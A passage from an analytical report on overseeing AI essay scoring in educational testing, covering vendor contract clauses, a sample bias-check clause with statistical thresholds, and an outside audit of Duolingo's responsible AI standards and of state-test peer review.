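| Human oversight | Leave final authority with people; log the AI's output, the reviewer's action and the final decision | Whether the score on one essay is a "high-stakes decision" |
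| Incidents | Report the scope, suspected causes and interim measures in writing | The deadline |
| Monitoring | Check performance, bias, drift and stability; summarise the results at least once a year | The limits that trigger action |
| State's rights | Get written approval before any foundational change; withdraw a component that the state no longer accepts | How quickly the vendor must withdraw it |

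The guide has strong requirements for human oversight. The vendor has to study how often reviewers override the AI, and change the training or workflow if reviewers seem to trust it too much or ignore it. The vendor also must not penalise staff solely for reasonable, documented disagreement with the AI. That protection is important because raters cannot check the AI well if their jobs depend on agreeing with it.

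However, two of the clauses may conflict. One prohibits the vendor from using AI scoring recommendations as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, while another allows rules that send some answers to AI alone. The second clause would permit the practice in Texas, where the engine alone scores most written answers, but the first might not, depending on whether an essay score is itself a decision or only contributes to one. A state that copies both clauses should define whether a score counts as a decision.

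Rupp defines an incident as an event in which an AI component departs materially from its documented design or expected performance. Reporting therefore depends on what the vendor has disclosed. If the vendor never wrote down how accurate its engine should be, it can argue that no incident occurred. Under a clause like Rupp's, the Massachusetts contractor would have owed the state a written account of the suspected cause of the 2025 scoring error. That account might not have been public, so a state should also secure the right to publish the cause, which would help other states that use similar software.

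A yearly monitoring summary is too slow for a testing season that lasts a few weeks. Rupp's guide also mentions reports on batches of answers during scoring. A state would benefit from requiring these reports in the contract, with a fixed delivery day.

The clause on withdrawing a component is the weakest. It requires the vendor to cooperate "on a mutually agreed schedule", so the vendor has a say in how long a rejected engine keeps scoring. The state needs the right to switch to human scoring immediately. The vendor will reasonably ask who pays the raters, and it is better to agree on that in advance.

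### Rewriting a vague promise

"Scores are checked for bias" is a promise that nobody can break, since any check of any size on any group would satisfy it. Rupp's sample wording is much better. It requires results for each group before launch and at every major update, and it makes the vendor notify the state if disparities exceed "agreed-upon thresholds". But the thresholds and the number of days are blank. A completed clause for essay scoring might read:

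> Before releasing scores from a testing window, the vendor shall report to the state the standardised mean difference between the engine's scores and human scores for each essay question and each group in Schedule A. The vendor shall calculate each difference from at least 1,500 of the group's answers, drawn at random and scored by trained raters who have not seen the engine's scores. If a group has fewer than 1,500 answers, raters shall score them all, and the raters' scores shall stand. The engine passes on a question if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.10 and +0.10 for every group with 1,500 or more answers. If the engine fails, the vendor shall notify the state within two business days and shall not release any score that the engine alone gave on that question until raters have rescored the answer or the state has accepted a written explanation. The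 vendor shall give the state the coded scores behind each difference so that the state can recalculate it.

Williamson and colleagues proposed the limit of 0.10 for groups. The sample size matters as much as the limit. With the spread of scores in the earlier example of 100 essays, the standard error of the difference is 0.076 for a group of 100 answers. If the contract required only that the measured difference stay within 0.10, an engine with no true difference would fail about one check in five, and an engine with a true difference of 0.15 would pass about one in four. For 1,500 answers, the standard error is 0.020. Under the stricter rule in point 3, an engine with no true difference would fail about one check in 600, and an engine with a true difference of 0.10 would pass only one in 40.

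Eight groups would need at most 12,000 human readings per question, and fewer in practice because every student belongs to several groups. Small states would pay relatively more, since more of their groups would fall below 1,500.

Point 4 allows a written explanation because a large difference can come from biased raters or from engine scores' usual tendency to fall closer to the average. The state, rather than the vendor, decides whether the explanation is good enough.

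### Eight Duolingo subgoals against public documents

Burstein intended Duolingo's standards to support auditing, and outsiders can attempt a small audit. The one below uses the 2025 technical manual, the 2024 case study by Burstein and colleagues, and Duolingo's published research on proctoring. "Met" means these documents contain what the subgoal requires. "Partly shown" means they describe a process without its results, or cover only part of the test. "Not shown" means they contain nothing specific.

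| Subgoal | Public evidence | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 Evaluate the accuracy and fairness of AI scoring | Correlations with raters of 0.85 for writing (2,460 sessions) and 0.84 for speaking (1,922); a method for finding bias | The average gap between engine and raters; the results of the bias checks | Partly shown |
| 1.1.5 Compare scores with outside measures | Overall correlations of 0.71 with TOEFL and 0.73 with IELTS; a study of university grades | Nothing that the subgoal requires | Met |
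| 1.2.7 Change and re-evaluate the AI after poor results | Change proposals; weekly reviews that lead to fixes | An example of a scorer or item generator that did badly and what followed | Partly shown |
| 2.1.4 Ensure that AI does not harm accommodations | A list of accommodations | Any check of how the AI scores people who use them | Not shown |
| 2.2.1 Document who is in the data used to build AI | Gender and seven first languages for the writing scorer | The same for the cheating detectors | Partly shown |
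| 2.2.5 Document bias in human ratings | An analysis that found raters' severity acceptable overall | Whether raters are harsher to some groups | Not shown |
| 3.3.2 Document proctors' AI tools, their training and how they report AI bias | Descriptions of the tools, monthly reports, calibration and retraining | How a proctor reports suspected bias in a tool | Partly shown |
| 4.3.5 Document how AI is used, how it performs and the risk of automation bias | The experiments with fake copy-typing alerts | Nothing that the subgoal requires | Met |

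A standard may be met in practice even if public documents don't show it. The change proposals contain fairness evidence for each new scoring model, so the bias results missing under 1.1.2 may well exist in files that outsiders cannot open. Duolingo also keeps an internal database of its practices and the documents that go with each standard. It could change some of these findings to "met" by publishing a table.

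A subgoal can also be marked "met" when the results are poor. Any correlation, however low, would have satisfied subgoal 1.1.5. The grades study compared students whom four US universities had admitted with different English tests. Average grades ranged from 3.48 to 3.72 for Duolingo, 3.47 to 3.75 for IELTS and 3.50 to 3.78 for TOEFL, with no significant difference. This is reassuring for those universities, but the study covered only students they had already admitted, and it gives little evidence on whether applicants with 120 do better than applicants with 100. Research in which proctors upheld half of the fake alerts was enough to meet subgoal 4.3.5. A company gets credit under the standards for disclosing bad results, which is worthwhile, but a university still has to decide what results are good enough.

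The audit also found a claim that an outside reviewer should challenge. Naismith and colleagues conclude that the engine bases its scores on the same aspects of writing and speaking as the raters do, and weights them equally, because its correlation with raters is close to the raters' correlation with each other. That does not follow, because an engine can agree with raters while relying on essay length, as Project Essay Grader did. The correlation also would not reveal an engine that scored every essay one point too low. The average gap between engine and raters would reveal this, so its omission matters.

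An auditor with access to the company's files could check much more. It would be best to start with the live system, picking ten changes at random from the past year's software log and asking for the proposal behind each, because starting from the proposals would miss any change made without one. The auditor could then check that each approval came before the launch and recalculate a few of the figures from the original data.

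### Outside audits and federal peer review

According to Naismith and colleagues, outsiders have evaluated the Duolingo test against the 2014 Joint Standards, while Duolingo evaluates the test against its own responsible AI standards. This means that no outsider has checked whether the test meets the AI standards.

One such evaluation appears to be *Analysis of the Scoring and Reliability for the Duolingo English Test* (2021), whose copyright Duolingo holds. Duolingo (2021) published a companion analysis of validity. For the scoring and reliability analysis, reviewers read public documents and a few earlier evaluations, and interviewed Duolingo staff. They reported a test–retest reliability of 0.90. As a rule of thumb, scores with serious consequences should reach at least 0.80.

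The reviewers were less demanding about item difficulty. They accepted that software predictions removed the need to pilot questions on people. For passages, their evidence included a correlation of 0.76 between the software's predictions and the levels experts had assigned. This correlation does not directly measure how hard test takers found the passages.

The evaluation is also out of date. The 2021 test had ten scored item formats, while the current one has 13 graded task types, several of them new. The responsible AI standards did not exist until 2023. Because the test changes every year, an audit of it should have an expiry date.

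Later outside work has focused on what the scores mean. ACS Ventures, a psychometric company, had twelve specialists check how Duolingo's scores correspond to the Common European Framework, and the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists reviewed the study. The Centre for Canadian Language Benchmarks ran a similar exercise for Canada's scale. These studies help an admissions office interpret a score of 105, but they do not test whether the engine is fair. Cushing was more critical, but she worked from public information and a competitor published her report. The test lacks a reviewer who is independent of the whole industry and can see the internal files.

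Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has a system for handling AI risks, but not that its scores are right.

**Peer review of US state tests.** State tests face a stronger check. The US Department of Education asks each state for evidence that its tests meet federal requirements, including validity, reliability, fairness and sound scoring. Outside specialists review the evidence, and the department decides whether the state has met the requirements. If it has not, the department can attach conditions to the state's federal funding. Rupp notes that the process generally follows the professional standards, and he wants vendors to supply their AI test results in a form that states can submit.

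Unlike Duolingo's arrangement, peer review has an outside judge and real consequences. But the reviewers mostly read what the state and its vendor have written, and they do not rescore essays. States submit evidence when a test is new or has changed significantly, so years can pass between reviews while the scoring engine goes through several versions. Peer review also does not apply to private tests that universities use for admission.

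There is little evidence of how far the testing industry applies its AI policies. For *AI in Assessment* (2026), the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital testing, asked organisations how they use AI, what benefits and problems they see, and, if they do not use it, whether they plan to. According to its announcement, the association intends to repeat the survey to track adoption, confidence and governance. Repeated surveys could show whether more organisations are adopting AI policies, but not whether staff follow them. After Ofqual updated its approach to AI, the association argued in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the task had moved from deciding whether to use AI to building the evidence and governance for using it well. The association favours AI in testing, and its argument amounts to an admission that much of the evidence is still missing.

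### Self-regulation and its critics

The basic objection to company standards is that the developer writes the rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules afterwards. Under its disclaimer, Duolingo's internal processes may differ from the standards, and the company may revise the document at any time. A test taker who proved that Duolingo had ignored a subgoal would therefore not have shown a breach. Proving that a subgoal was ignored would also often be hard, because the subgoals set no numerical limits. In England, by contrast, an exam board that let AI alone decide a student's mark would break the regulator's rules, as Ofqual (2026) has repeated.

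A company can also leave out subjects that are awkward for it. Burstein and colleagues acknowledge that Duolingo's standards do not cover environmental or labour effects. They say the company is working on estimating the environmental impact of its models, and that employees have not suffered, because the company retrained them to work with generative AI. That statement covers employees, but the standards also mention contractors who might review items for bias and label data. In April 2025 Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. The announcement concerned the whole company, not the test in particular, but it shows why a standard on labour would be useful.

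One reply from developers is that a company can revise its standards as soon as its methods change. This is a fair point, but the third version of Duolingo's standards made only editorial changes and updated the references, in a period when language models changed a great deal.

Duolingo also invites public comments and says that its updates take them into account. The third version does not list the comments or the company's responses, so commenters cannot tell whether their comments changed anything. Publishing a short table of comments and replies, as regulators often do after a consultation, would take little work.

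Peer-reviewed research is a better answer. The fake-alert experiments exposed a serious weakness in Duolingo's own proctoring, and no outsider could have run them. The company also explains its methods to non-specialists, for instance in a post on how it looks for questions that are unfairly hard for some groups. But the company chooses what to study and publish. Journal reviewers judge whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data, and they can't know whether the live test still works as the paper describes.

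The last two replies concern trade secrets and test security. Rupp accepts that vendors may keep their code and training data private, but expects them to share most other information with the state. Where details really are sensitive, an auditor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, as financial auditors do.

Security is a good reason to hide how a cheating detector works, since cheats could use the details to avoid it, but not to hide how often the detector is wrong. A table of false-alarm rates by first language would not help cheats avoid detection, and universities and honest test takers could use it to judge whether the detector is fair.
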